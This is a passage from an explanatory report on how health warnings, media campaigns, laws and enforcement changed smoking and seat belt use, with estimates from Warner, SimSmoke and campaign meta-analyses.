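Worried smokers could switch to a different cigarette, which was easier than quitting. Filtered cigarettes had existed since the 1930s but made up 1 per cent of the market in 1952. After the cancer news, manufacturers advertised filters as a way to remove the harmful parts of smoke. Filtered cigarettes had 38 per cent of the market by 1957 and were the main product by 1960. Brands that delivered less tar and nicotine in machine tests also grew quickly, from 4 per cent of sales in 1970 to 56 per cent in 1981. By then the industry had been spending heavily to promote them.

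These changes were larger and faster than any fall in smoking, and some economists regard them as the public's main response to the warnings. However, they did not remove the hazard. Smokers of low-nicotine cigarettes tend to compensate, for example by smoking more of them, to get a certain amount of nicotine. In 1981 the Surgeon General concluded that no cigarette was safe. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment* leaves the net effect on health open, since switching might have reduced some smokers' exposure while keeping others from quitting. Surveys in the 1970s found that many smokers thought some cigarettes carried little or no risk.

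Health officials shared the blame for this. In 1966 experts convened by the Surgeon General recommended lowering tar and nicotine. Two years later a government pamphlet advised people who did not want to quit to choose a cigarette with less tar, take fewer puffs and leave the end unsmoked. Like the early advice to lay babies on their sides, this was clear and easy to follow, but it offered a poor substitute. A safe substitute would have had to supply nicotine without smoke, and American regulators did not approve nicotine gum until 1984.

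The companies also tried to stop people from believing the warning. In December 1953 their executives met and, with the help of the publicity firm Hill & Knowlton, agreed on a common strategy. They published a "Frank Statement" across the country, in which they professed their commitment to public health, and founded a research committee whose first scientific head, Clarence Cook Little, publicly questioned the evidence. According to the U.S. Surgeon General's 2014 report, the industry then spent decades denying the harm, attacking the studies and paying for research meant to draw attention elsewhere.

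The tobacco industry argued that statistics could not prove that smoking caused disease. In a government survey in 1966, over 60 per cent of smokers accepted this argument and said that the link with cancer remained unproven. The industry may not have persuaded them, because people who don't want to quit have their own reasons for finding fault with the evidence. But well over half of smokers also thought that most people would not be convinced until the industry admitted the harm, so its denials probably influenced opinion.

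Advertising money also influenced what the press printed. After the broadcast ban, tobacco companies more than doubled their spending on magazines, from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976. Major magazines in one sample cut their coverage of smoking and health by 65 per cent in the years after the ban. The ban was meant to limit cigarette promotion, but it may therefore also have limited what the public could learn about cigarettes.

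### Warner's estimate of the long-run effect

If most of the early falls were temporary, it may seem odd that researchers credit the anti-smoking campaign with an enormous effect over several decades. The two findings are compatible because smoking is a habit. Let $G_t$ be the gap in year $t$ between what people would have smoked without the campaign and what they did smoke. Then, in simplified form,

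$$G_t = E_t + \lambda G_{t-1}$$

where $E_t$ is the reduction that year's events cause directly and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the previous year's gap that carries over. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8. A single event that lowers consumption by 5 per cent leaves a gap of less than 2 per cent five years later. The same push repeated every year builds towards a gap of $5/(1-0.8) = 25$ per cent.

Warner fitted a model with this carry-over to American cigarette consumption from 1947 to 1987, using prices and variables for anti-smoking events. Adding back the estimated effect of those events suggested that, without the campaign, consumption per adult in 1987 would have been 79% above its actual level at the prices smokers paid. It would have been 89% above if the price, after inflation, had also stayed at its 1963 level.

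Warner called the first 79 points the "publicity effect". The other ten are the effect of price changes, which count as part of the campaign only if legislators raised taxes because of the health evidence. They may well have done so, since states increased their taxes steadily in the eight years after the report. The price effect is small partly because cigarettes became cheaper in real terms between 1972 and 1981, when states held back from raising taxes for fear of smuggling from places with lower taxes.

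The publicity effect is what remains of the campaign's effect after prices are taken out, so it covers more than information. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment* defines the campaign to include changing social norms and even the tobacco companies' reactions, and the publicity effect also includes the effect of laws. An index of state smoking restrictions closely tracked the fall in consumption after 1973, but Warner thought both reflected growing disapproval of smoking. Because news, disapproval and laws all grew together, a regression on one national series cannot divide the 79 points among them.

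The estimate also depends on the assumption that smoking would have kept spreading. Warner and a colleague, Murt, defended this assumption using data on women. Women had taken up smoking two or three decades later than men, and before 1964 their smoking rate was rising as men's once had. It then levelled off until the late 1970s, although many people took the flat rate to mean that women had ignored the warnings. If the rise had continued, 54 per cent of women born in the 1950s would have been smokers in 1985, compared with the 32 per cent who were. For men born in the same decade, the figures were 66 and 38 per cent. Across all ages, Warner estimated that the country had 56 million smokers in 1985 instead of 91 million.

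It seems reasonable to assume that smoking would have risen somewhat further without tobacco control, especially among women, but this assumption becomes harder to defend over longer periods, since fashions change over fifty years even without a health warning. Warner, Sexton and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of tobacco control on adult per capita cigarette consumption*, extended the analysis to 2011 and concluded that consumption would have been nearly five times as high without tobacco control. Americans smoked about 1,200 cigarettes per adult in 2012, so this implies nearly 6,000 per adult, well above the actual peak of about 4,400 in the early 1960s. There is little doubt that tobacco control reduced smoking, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

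### SimSmoke and the effect of price

SimSmoke is a computer simulation designed to separate the effects of measures that Warner had to assess together. It begins with the number of current, former and never smokers in 1965, by age and sex. Each year some people start smoking, some quit and some relapse, and each new policy changes the rates of starting, quitting and relapse by a set percentage. Comparing runs of the model with and without a policy gives an estimate of that policy's effect.

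In the SimSmoke model, adult smoking in 2014 was nearly 55 per cent lower than it would have been without the policies introduced after 1965. The anti-smoking broadcasts lowered it by about 24 per cent and price rises by another 24 per cent. Smoke-free laws, help with quitting and spending on tobacco control each lowered it by between 3 and 5.5 per cent. The reductions multiply rather than add, so the broadcasts and price rises together lowered smoking by about 42 per cent ($1 - 0.76 \times 0.76 \approx 0.42$).

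These results are less precise than they look. As Levy and colleagues explain, the policy effects came originally from literature reviews and an expert panel, so the simulation's results mostly follow from what its builders already believed. The model also doesn't represent social norms separately, so any change in them appears as a policy effect. Because the comparison holds policies at their 1965 level, the results leave out any effect the 1964 report had already had.

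Of the two large figures, the one for the broadcasts is more doubtful. Consumption fell by 5 per cent while they were on the air and rose when they stopped. More than forty years later, the effect could be 24 per cent only if many of the people who quit stayed off cigarettes and many of the teenagers who were put off never started. Some surely did, but the studies that found a temporary effect are evidence against one that large.

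The price figure has firmer support. Economists measure how strongly people respond to a price by its elasticity:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{percentage change in smoking}}{\text{percentage change in price}}$$

Levy and colleagues use a price elasticity of −0.2 for American adults, meaning that a 10 per cent price increase lowers the number of smokers by 2 per cent. Young people respond more to price. *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model* uses −0.6 for ages 14 to 17 and −0.1 for ages 35 to 64, perhaps because teenagers have less money and are less addicted.

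Between 1993 and 2012 the price of a pack, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.75 to $5.60. For a change as large as this, the ratio of the prices has to be raised to the power of the elasticity:

$$\left(\frac{5.60}{1.75}\right)^{-0.2} = 3.2^{-0.2} \approx 0.79$$

If nothing else had changed, the higher price would have reduced the number of adult smokers by about 21 per cent, close to SimSmoke's 24 per cent for the whole period since 1965. Warner found such a small role for price partly because the original estimate stopped in 1987, before this increase. Information and norms probably reduced smoking more than price did in the first two decades, and price became much more important later.

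A mistake about cigarette prices can distort an estimate of how much health information reduced smoking. Canada put large picture warnings on cigarette packs in 2000–2001, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calculated that they had reduced smoking by only 0.5 per cent. The FDA had assumed that Canadian companies passed a tobacco tax on to their customers. Researchers who used the prices people actually paid, and corrected other errors, estimated a reduction of 12 to 20 per cent. By then, a US court had struck down a rule requiring similar pictures, partly because of doubts that they would reduce smoking.

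### Smoke-free laws as cause and effect

Arizona restricted smoking in several kinds of public place in 1973, and Minnesota passed a broader law in 1975. By the mid-1980s about 80 per cent of Americans lived under some restriction. The number of local laws grew quickly after 1986, when the Surgeon General concluded that smoke caused disease in bystanders.

Places with laws restricting smoking have fewer smokers, but the laws may not be the reason. Legislators can restrict smoking more easily where fewer voters smoke. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment* describes three early statistical studies, none of which concluded that the laws had caused the lower consumption. One, by Chaloupka and Saffer, found that causation probably ran the other way, with low demand for cigarettes making a law more likely.

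Opinion had shifted before most of the laws passed. In 1970, 72 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men who had never smoked wanted smoking allowed in fewer places. By 1983 even most smokers agreed that they should not smoke around nonsmokers. Early laws may have done little more than formalise an emerging norm, though they would also have made nonsmokers more confident about objecting.

The strictest laws, complete bans on smoking in restaurants and bars, came later still. They covered less than 1 per cent of the country's restaurants before 2002 and 77 per cent by 2014. The share of bars covered rose from zero to 65 per cent over much the same period. Adult smoking had already halved by 2004, so these bans cannot explain most of the decline, though they may have helped afterwards. In the SimSmoke model, a well-enforced ban in all indoor workplaces is assumed to lower smoking by 6 per cent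 and raise the rate of quitting by the same proportion, because a smoker who has to go outside for every cigarette has fewer chances to smoke and more reason to stop.

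## Seat belts: a known risk, little use, then laws

Unlike smokers, who had to overcome an addiction to act on health warnings, drivers who believed the warnings about seat belts only had to fasten a strap that was already in the car. Federal rules had required belts in new American cars since 1968, and a lap and shoulder belt lowers a front-seat occupant's risk of fatal injury by about 45 per cent. Yet Bigelow (1979), in *Review of Programs Designed to Encourage Use of Safety Belts*, reported that only 14 per cent of drivers wore one. Bigelow, who worked for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that belts could save 15,000 to 20,000 of the 50,000 people who died on American roads each year if everyone wore them.

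The advice to wear a seat belt had much in common with the advice to lay babies on their backs. It was simple and free to follow, and the danger fell on the people in the car. Most parents followed the advice about babies, but most drivers ignored belts until laws required them. Advice can therefore fail to change behaviour on a large scale even when it is clear, free to follow and concerns a danger to the person acting.

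### Campaigns on television

The National Safety Council, a safety charity, began promoting belts in 1961 with the Ad Council, through which the advertising industry supports public causes. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* reports that the charity's president, Howard Pyle, preferred facts and figures and hoped logic would be enough. In 1968 the charity received $51.5 million worth of free media time for its messages. *Alternatives to Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems*, a background paper from the early 1980s, reports that interviews found no change in the share of people who said they wore belts. This is striking because a campaign like this gives people a reason to exaggerate their belt use.

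The messages may have been dull, or belt use might have fallen without them. Researchers tested these possibilities with comparison groups. In 1971 NHTSA sponsored heavy broadcasting of belt messages in one California town, moderate broadcasting in a second and none in a third. Using 22,000 vehicle observations and 2,000 telephone interviews, Fleischer (1972) concluded in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety* that the messages had little effect on belt use or attitudes.

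The best-known test is Robertson, Kelley and colleagues' *A controlled study of the effect of television messages* (1974). They used a cable television system built for marketing research, in which two cables served different households. After a survey of how belt users differed from other drivers, they showed six professionally made messages on only one cable. Observers then recorded whether drivers from each group of households wore belts, and found no significant difference.

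This design avoids most of the problems that make a national campaign hard to judge. Both groups could see the same news and drive the same new cars, and the researchers did not have to rely on drivers' own reports. But both groups had probably heard belt messages for years, so the experiment measured the effect of additional television messages, not what people would have done had they never heard of belts.

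The car industry tried again in 1977, spending about $900,000 on a nine-week campaign in south-east Michigan. It paid for carefully placed commercials instead of relying on donated airtime. The industry's own survey of more than 42,000 cars found a rise of four or five percentage points in seat belt use. Two independent surveys found no significant change, though they covered fewer places.

### A small risk, taken 40,000 times

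The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, argued that drivers ignored belts because they thought about one trip at a time. About one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and about one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made some 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. If each trip carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one fatal accident over those years is

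$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{3{,}500{,}000}\right)^{40{,}000} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1 per cent. The same calculation gives a 33 per cent chance of at least one disabling injury.

Adding up the risk over a lifetime of driving does not by itself make a seat belt more worthwhile, because the driver also has to fasten it 40,000 times. Suppose that fastening it takes five seconds and that a fatal crash takes away 40 years of life. With a 45 per cent reduction in risk, each use of the belt gains about 160 seconds of life on average. The belt is therefore worth wearing on one trip or on all of them, unless the driver finds it very uncomfortable.

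Slovic and colleagues argued that people do not multiply in this way. Nobody can worry about everything, so people tend to treat a sufficiently unlikely danger as impossible. In an earlier experiment, players of a farm management game could insure against hazards that all had the same expected loss. Only 33 per cent insured against a 0.002 chance of losing $247,500, and with it the farm, while 73 per cent insured against a 0.25 chance of losing $1,980.

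Experience also discourages seat belt use, because drivers who skip the belt avoid the inconvenience and are unharmed on each safe trip, and those who wear it see no benefit. Most drivers consider themselves better than average, which makes accidents seem like something that happens to other people.

Many people also found the belts confining. Bigelow lists false beliefs that NHTSA's pamphlets tried to correct, including that a belt would trap its wearer in a burning or sinking car and that it was safer to be thrown clear. But ignorance cannot have been the main obstacle. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* cites a 1985 study in which 86 per cent of Americans believed that belts saved lives but only 41 per cent said they used them. Observers had counted only 14 per cent wearing belts the year before, so some of the 41 per cent were probably exaggerating.

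Slovic and colleagues suggested telling drivers their lifetime risk, and tried this on 79 people, mostly students. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39 per cent expected to wear belts more, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those who saw the figures for one trip. The researchers also told the first group that belts were important and the second that they were unnecessary, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the figures.

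A field experiment gave less encouraging results. In *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages* (1983), Waller, Li and colleagues recruited people around Chapel Hill, North Carolina, for what they described as a health study, and analysed results for 234 of them. Some saw a message about seat belts, one version of which was based on the one-in-three lifetime chance of injury. They then telephoned up to 15 times to hear their message again. Others got a message about exercise and the heart. Staff in a parking booth noted who arrived wearing a belt.

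Belt use among people who got the one-in-three message rose from 53 to 62 per cent between the first and last visits, but it also rose from 32 to 50 per cent in one of the groups that heard only about the heart. Waller and colleagues concluded that the belt messages had no observable effect. The study could have missed a modest effect, because each group had only about 40 members and a local belt campaign was running at the same time. Still, few public campaigns could repeat a message to each person so often.

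### Buzzers and the ignition interlock

From 1972 most new American cars had a light and buzzer that came on for at least a minute if someone in the front seat was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by knotting the belt or leaving it buckled behind them. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study in six metropolitan areas in which 25 per cent of drivers wore belts in 1972 cars with buzzers, compared with 23 per cent in 1972 cars without them.

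NHTSA then required 1974-model cars to have an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had put on their belts. The agency seems to have funded only one trial beforehand. It used rental cars, whose drivers had little reason to disable a device they would soon hand back. Even so, a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

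The interlock worked at first. In February 1974, 76 per cent of drivers of the new cars wore belts, a higher rate than in most countries where the law required it. By June 1975 the figure had fallen to 43 per cent, as owners disconnected the device or found ways round it. Any habit the interlock had created soon faded without it. Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977) reports 29 per cent belt use in cars of that model year in a later count in 11 cities.

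Between 15 and 40 per cent of the interlocks also malfunctioned. Congress ended the requirement in 1974 after a debate about "Big Brotherism". It also barred long buzzers, and NHTSA settled for a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. When researchers tried an eight-second version in rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 per cent of drivers wore belts, compared with 12.8 per cent in cars with no reminder.

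A few manufacturers had been able to change every new car within a year, which was one of the conditions that might make a warning effective. But the interlock forced drivers to fasten their seat belts, which most had chosen not to do, and they could complain to Congress. A stronger car body might remove the hazard without the driver's help.

### How the states came to pass laws

The same resistance blocked belt laws for a decade. In 1973 Congress offered extra highway money to states that made belts compulsory, then withdrew the offer the following year. Legislators introduced about 50 bills in 27 states in 1973 and 1974, and the only one to pass covered school buses in Maine. Wisconsin passed a law forbidding its motor vehicle department to require belts. In Oregon, supporters of a bill said they could answer every objection except the claim that people had a right to take the risk.

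That objection is weaker for small children, who cannot choose whether to take the risk. Tennessee passed the first law requiring child restraints in 1977, though it let an older passenger hold the child instead. Every state had a child-seat law by 1985, and over that period child-seat use rose from less than 15 per cent to over 50 per cent, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*.

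Laws requiring adults to wear seat belts grew out of a dispute about airbags. NHTSA had tried since 1969 to make manufacturers install automatic protection, either airbags or belts that fastened themselves. It cancelled the requirement in 1981, but the Supreme Court ordered it to reconsider. Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, announced a compromise in 1984. Manufacturers would have to phase in automatic protection from the 1987 model year, but the requirement could lapse if states containing two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws by April 1989.

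Manufacturers now had a reason to want belt laws, and a deadline. They founded Traffic Safety Now, which lobbied in nearly every state that went on to pass a belt law. New York had acted before this effort began, at the urging of a coalition of medical groups. Its law, the first in the country for adults, took effect on 1 December 1984. By 1987, more than 30 states had belt laws. The manufacturers never met Dole's threshold, so they still had to install automatic protection, and Americans ended up with both belt laws and airbags.

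Observed belt use followed the laws closely:

| Year | Laws and enforcement | Belt use (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | No state requires adults to wear belts | 11 |
| 1984 | New York's law takes effect in December | 14 |
| 1987 | More than 30 states have laws | 42 |
| 1990 | More states have laws, but most are hard to enforce | 49 |
| 2000 | Several states have strengthened their laws, and police run national campaigns | 71 |
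| 2006 | More states have strengthened their laws | over 80 |
| 2025 | Police in 35 states can stop a driver for not wearing a belt | 91.3 |

*The Impact of Legislation, Enforcement, and Sanctions on Safety Belt Use* (National Academies, 2007) gives the 2006 figure, and *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (NHTSA, 2026) gives the latest. Survey methods changed in the early 1990s, so small differences across that decade are weak evidence of a change in belt use.

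What would have happened without intervention is easier to estimate for seat belts than for smoking. Belt use had been low and roughly flat for years, so no earlier trend could explain a jump of 28 percentage points in three years. Dinh-Zarr, Sleet and colleagues (2001), in *Reviews of Evidence Regarding Interventions to Increase the Use of Safety Belts*, found that state laws raised observed use by a median of 33 percentage points.

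An advertising campaign with two talking crash-test dummies, Vince and Larry, started in 1985, according to AEF's *Seat Belt Education (1985-Present)*. The laws were spreading at the same time, so the campaign may also have increased belt use, but it cannot explain why use rose so sharply in individual states when their laws took effect.

In other countries, too, belt use rose far more after laws than after publicity. Victoria, in Australia, passed the world's first belt law in 1970. Intensive publicity in the late 1960s had brought Australian belt use to only about 22 per cent, but use rose to about 75 per cent once every state had a law. Britain ran campaigns through much of the 1970s, and a large one using television, radio and newspapers produced a small increase that soon faded. When belts became compulsory in 1983, use rose from between 30 and 40 per cent to at least 95 per cent. Better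 belt design or growing awareness of road deaths is unlikely to explain such large increases in each country just as its law took effect.

Deaths fell by less than the rise in belt use might suggest. If a share $p$ of people wear belts that lower their risk of death by 45 per cent, then

$$\text{deaths} \propto 1 - 0.45p$$

A rise in $p$ from 0.14 to 0.47 should lower deaths by about 16 per cent, but the median fall in the studies that Dinh-Zarr and colleagues reviewed was 9 per cent. One possible reason is that the people most prone to serious crashes, such as young men and drunk drivers, were the least likely to obey the laws. It is less likely that drivers took more risks because they felt safer, since Dinh-Zarr and colleagues found no study linking greater belt use to riskier driving.

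### Primary laws and police checks

Most of the early American laws were weaker than those abroad. A primary enforcement law lets police stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt. Under a secondary law, they need another reason for the stop, such as speeding. Secondary laws were a compromise with opponents, and no other country had them.

All 13 studies in Dinh-Zarr and colleagues' review favoured primary laws. In 2002 belt use was 80 per cent in states with primary laws and 69 per cent in other states. As with smoke-free laws, part of that gap may have existed before the laws did. States that changed from a secondary to a primary law provide better evidence, because each can be compared with itself before the change. Their belt use rose by more than ten percentage points on average soon afterwards. By 2025 the gap between the two groups of states had narrowed to about three points, with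 belt use at 91.9 per cent in states with primary laws and 88.7 per cent in the others.

Puerto Rico's experience shows that a seat belt law may achieve little without enforcement. Belt use was very high just after the law passed in 1973. Legislators then replaced fines for the first two offences with warnings, police largely lost interest, and by late 1974 use had dropped to about 7 per cent. A large publicity campaign in 1975, with police issuing warnings, raised use to 25 per cent, and the return of fines raised it to 33 per cent. When enforcement lapsed again, use fell back to 7 per cent despite further publicity in 1976 and 1978.

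Visible police checks raised belt use in Elmira, New York, from 49 to 77 per cent during a well-publicised effort in the 1980s. NHTSA later paid for repeated waves of checks in other states. These raised use by 16 or 17 percentage points where police had a primary law, but by only five or six where they had a secondary one. In 1993 North Carolina launched Click It or Ticket, a programme named for the threat of a fine rather than the danger of a crash, and most states later adopted it.

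People who still do not wear seat belts are unusually likely to die in crashes. In 2024 about 9 per cent of front-seat occupants were unbelted during the day, but they made up 39.7 per cent of daytime deaths in those seats. If the missing belt were the only difference between them and other occupants, their share of deaths would have been about 15 per cent. They must also have more severe crashes, so getting them to buckle up could save more lives than their share of occupants would imply.

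### What information contributed

Information did persuade some of the people who could change the law. In Australia, surgeons, doctors, the news media and Victoria's motoring club made the case for compulsory belts to a sceptical government. Doctors did the same in New York. In the 1970s, supporters of a belt bill in Oregon were eight votes short in the state's House of Representatives. They got permission to show a film about belts in the chamber, and the House then passed the bill, but it later failed in the Senate.

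A publicity campaign that failed to persuade drivers could still help a law pass, because legislators who preferred persuasion could see that it had been tried. In France, belt use was no higher than 28 per cent after six months of government publicity in 1973, and supporters of a compulsory law used this to argue for the one passed later that year.

Campaigns may also have made the public more willing to accept laws, but this is harder to establish. Ontario's publicity raised belt use by only two percentage points between 1974 and 1976, though officials later thought it had made the later law easier to introduce. The Transportation Research Board reports a similar belief about NHTSA's work with doctors, teachers and employers in the early 1980s. Neither claim is based on measurement, and people who ran a campaign with little visible effect have an obvious reason to say it helped in some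 other way.

The small experiment by Slovic and colleagues provides some better evidence. Among people who saw the lifetime risks, 78 per cent favoured mandatory protection (belts or airbags), compared with 54 per cent of those who saw the risks of one trip. Supporting a rule takes less effort than remembering a belt on every journey, so information could plausibly affect support for a law more than belt use.

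Nationally, though, much of the change in opinion seems to have come after the laws. In one poll from the late 1970s, more than three-quarters of Americans opposed compulsory belts. By about 2000, when nearly every state had a belt law, 86 per cent supported such laws. Some people may have come to accept the evidence, but many had probably just got used to wearing a belt and seeing others do it.

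Reminders may also work better now that wearing a seat belt is normal. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, ran a randomised trial with 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt. After six weeks of automated text messages, 41 per cent said they always wore one, compared with 20 per cent of the control group. That difference is larger than any the television campaigns produced, and the participants had grown up with belt laws. However, the trial relied on self-reports and did not show whether the change lasted.

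## How much media campaigns change behaviour, and what enforcement adds

Television and radio campaigns persuaded few drivers to wear seat belts, but belts might be an unusually hard case. To find out, researchers have pooled evaluations of campaigns on many subjects in meta-analyses. They convert the results to a common scale, average them, and check whether campaigns with a particular feature, such as a warning about fines, did better than the rest.

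*U.S. health campaign effectiveness* (Snyder and Hamilton, 2000) pooled 48 American campaigns and found an average correlation of r = 0.09 between exposure to a campaign and behaviour. Snyder and Hamilton translated this as roughly nine more people in every hundred doing what the campaign advised.

The translation depends on how common the behaviour is. If a share $p$ of people do it, averaged over those who saw the campaign and an equal number who did not, then

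$$\text{change} = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} \times \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The first factor converts r into a number of standard deviations, and the second is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no behaviour. When half of people do it, an r of 0.09 gives 0.18 × 0.5, or nine in a hundred. When only a tenth do, it gives 0.18 × 0.3, or about five in a hundred.

The full paper, Snyder, Hamilton and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns on Behavior* (2004), covered 168,362 respondents and gave separate results for each kind of behaviour. Seat-belt campaigns had the largest average effect, at 0.15, followed by campaigns on oral health at 0.13 and on reducing alcohol use at 0.09. Campaigns on smoking and on heart disease each averaged 0.05, and those on cancer screening and on sexual behaviour each averaged 0.04.

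A later meta-analysis, which compared campaign communities with control communities in studies published up to 2012, found an average effect (r) of only 0.05 on behaviour and 0.10 on knowledge. The campaigns did not significantly increase people's confidence that they could do what was advised. If half of people already do something, an r of 0.05 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.2, not far above the 1.11 that Albarracín and colleagues found for programmes that targeted knowledge.

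### Campaigns that announced enforcement

Seat belts may have come first because many belt campaigns warned drivers that police would be checking. The Communication Initiative's summary of the 2004 paper gives results for the studies that measured a change in the percentage of people doing the advised thing:

| Type of campaign | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| With an enforcement message | 17 |
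| To start a new behaviour, without enforcement | 5 |
| To prevent an unwanted behaviour | 3 |
| To stop an old behaviour, without enforcement | 3 |

The overall average was about eight points, which underestimates the likely effect of a campaign backed by police and overestimates that of most others. Enforcement messages explained most of why campaigns seemed better at getting people to start a behaviour than to stop one.

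The obvious explanation for this enforcement effect is that people want to avoid a fine. *The Effectiveness of Increased Police Enforcement as a General Deterrent* (Watson, 1986) describes a test of this in British Columbia, where seat belts had been compulsory since 1977 but police in many places rarely enforced the law. For two weeks, newspaper advertisements and radio announcements in one community stressed the fine for not wearing a belt. Over the next two weeks, police issued many more tickets. The test changed the risk of having to pay the fine, while the amount stayed the same throughout.

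Observers recorded belt use in 399 vehicles at each stage. The share of drivers wearing belts rose from 44.6 per cent to 62.7 per cent after the publicity, then to 74.4 per cent after the ticketing. Ten weeks later it was still 71.4 per cent. In a control community, the share fell from 60.9 to 56.6 per cent, apparently because the police there had reassigned officers and enforced the law less.

More than half of the increase in belt use came before the heavy ticketing. Publicity about belts can evidently work quickly when it concerns a fine, but it may not account for all of those 18 points, because police had begun issuing a few extra tickets early and drivers may have told one another about them.

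An announcement of police checks may also suggest to drivers that other people will soon be wearing belts, or that they should wear one themselves. Belt use in British Columbia had earlier risen from 33 to 72 per cent when the law took effect, then fallen to 52 per cent by March 1981 as drivers realised that police were unlikely to stop them. The law still expressed the expectation that people wear belts, so the decline suggests that the threat of a fine mattered more than that expectation. But belt use did not fall all the way back to 33 per cent, possibly because of habit or a new norm.

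The apparent effect of enforcement messages may mostly reflect their use in seat-belt campaigns. The examples of these messages that Snyder and colleagues give concern belts, and a campaign can threaten a penalty only if the behaviour breaks a law. No law forbids eating too much fat or missing a mammogram. Fastening a belt takes seconds and involves no addiction, so belt campaigns might have done well even without enforcement. The topic of a campaign explained more of the variation in results than any other characteristic that Snyder and colleagues tested.

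This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the record of belt campaigns without enforcement. The cable television experiment found no effect. CTRE's *Communicating Highway Safety* (2002), a review from Iowa State University, describes an Indiana campaign that reached two-thirds of the state's adults, but belt use did not rise.

*Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour* (Wakefield, Loken and Hornik, 2010), a review in *The Lancet*, found strong evidence that campaigns reduce drink-driving when police enforcement accompanies them, but little evidence that campaigns get people to drink less. Police can breath-test drivers, but nobody checks how much people drink at home. Enforcement therefore probably helps campaigns on more than seat belts, but perhaps only when police can detect the behaviour.

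### What each checkpoint adds

Recent belt campaigns have produced much smaller gains than 17 points. Taylor, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Studies That Relate Amount of Enforcement to Magnitude of Safety*, found that publicised enforcement raised belt use by an average of 3.5 points, from 77.9 to 81.4 per cent. One reason is that fewer people were left to persuade. But the campaigns also persuaded a smaller share of them, about 16 per cent of people not wearing belts, compared with more than half of unbelted drivers in Watson's experiment. People who still refuse after years of belt laws are probably the hardest to change.

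Taylor and colleagues also tried to estimate how much each component contributed. Each additional weekly checkpoint per 100,000 residents was associated with a further rise of 0.76 points in belt use, though this estimate rests on only six studies. They found no significant link between belt use and how many extra hours officers worked. This may be because drivers respond to enforcement they can see, or because the studies varied too much for a link to show up.

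Spending on publicity seemed to help until 2008. An extra nine cents per resident, in 2018 dollars, was associated with a rise of about one point, up to 50 cents per resident. Spending more than that made no detectable difference. Taylor and colleagues found no significant effect of spending after 2008.

### Campaigns that hand out the product

Enforcement adds a penalty for ignoring a campaign. Organisers can also make the advice easier to follow by supplying the products people need. Robinson, Tansil and colleagues (2014), in *Mass Media Health Communication Campaigns Combined with Health-Related Product Distribution*, reviewed 22 studies of campaigns that supplied free or discounted products, including bicycle helmets, booster seats, condoms and nicotine replacement. Among results that could be expressed in percentage points, the median increase in the promoted behaviour was 8.4 points.

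They compared this with the results of Snyder and colleagues, whose campaigns gave out no products, and concluded that giving out products made a large difference. They calculated that the advised behaviour rose by 77.8 per cent of its starting level with products and by about 10 per cent without them. But Snyder and colleagues seem to have reported percentage points, since they illustrate an 8 per cent change as 8,000 more people in a city of 100,000. In percentage points, the rise was 8.4 with products and 5 for campaigns that promoted a new behaviour without enforcement.

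The few direct comparisons point the same way. Condom use rose by a median of 4 points in four campaigns that distributed condoms and 1.5 points in four that did not, though it fell after some campaigns in both groups. In one anti-smoking campaign, calls to a stop-smoking line rose by about 50 per cent after a message alone and by about 100 per cent when the message came with an offer of a free cigarette substitute. Supplying products probably helps, but by less than the headline comparison implies.

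A substitute need not be free if people can buy it as easily as what they already use. THCU (2010), an annotated bibliography on health communication, describes a campaign that asked people to switch to low-fat milk, which only required shoppers to pick up a different carton. Low-fat milk's share of milk sales rose from 29 to 46 per cent in the month after the campaign and was still at the higher level six months later.

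Wakefield and colleagues concluded that campaigns also work better when people have to act once or occasionally, as with a vaccination, than when they have to change a daily habit. They mention aspirin for children, which doctors had linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare but often fatal illness. Aspirin use and the disease both fell abruptly after news coverage of the dispute over the risk. After warning labels appeared on the bottles, the disease declined further and almost disappeared. As with infant sleep position, parents had an easy alternative, which was to use another medicine for fever.

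### A billion dollars against marijuana

Robert Hornik, a co-author of the *Lancet* review, told a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Communicating to Advance the Public's Health* (2015) that campaigns often fail because they have no realistic plan for getting people to see the message enough times. Money can buy that exposure, but the campaign may still fail.

Between 1998 and 2004 the US Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a campaign to keep young people aged 9 to 18 from using marijuana, with television and radio advertisements aimed at them and their parents. Some local studies found benefits, for example among teenagers who crave novelty and excitement. But according to Wakefield and colleagues, a national evaluation found no favourable effect on young people's attitudes to marijuana or their use of it. Parents talked to their children about drugs more but did not supervise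 them more closely.

There was even some evidence that seeing more of the advertisements made young people more inclined to try marijuana. Wakefield and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have implied that marijuana use was common, and therefore normal. If so, the advertisements worked against the social norm against marijuana use that their warning needed to be effective.

The tobacco company Philip Morris ran advertisements against youth smoking with a similar result, as teenagers who had seen more of them had stronger intentions to smoke. The advertisements gave teenagers few reasons not to smoke other than their age, which may have made cigarettes more attractive as something for adults. These studies compared people who had seen more advertisements with people who had seen fewer, so part of the difference may reflect existing differences between the two groups.

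### Why the averages are uncertain

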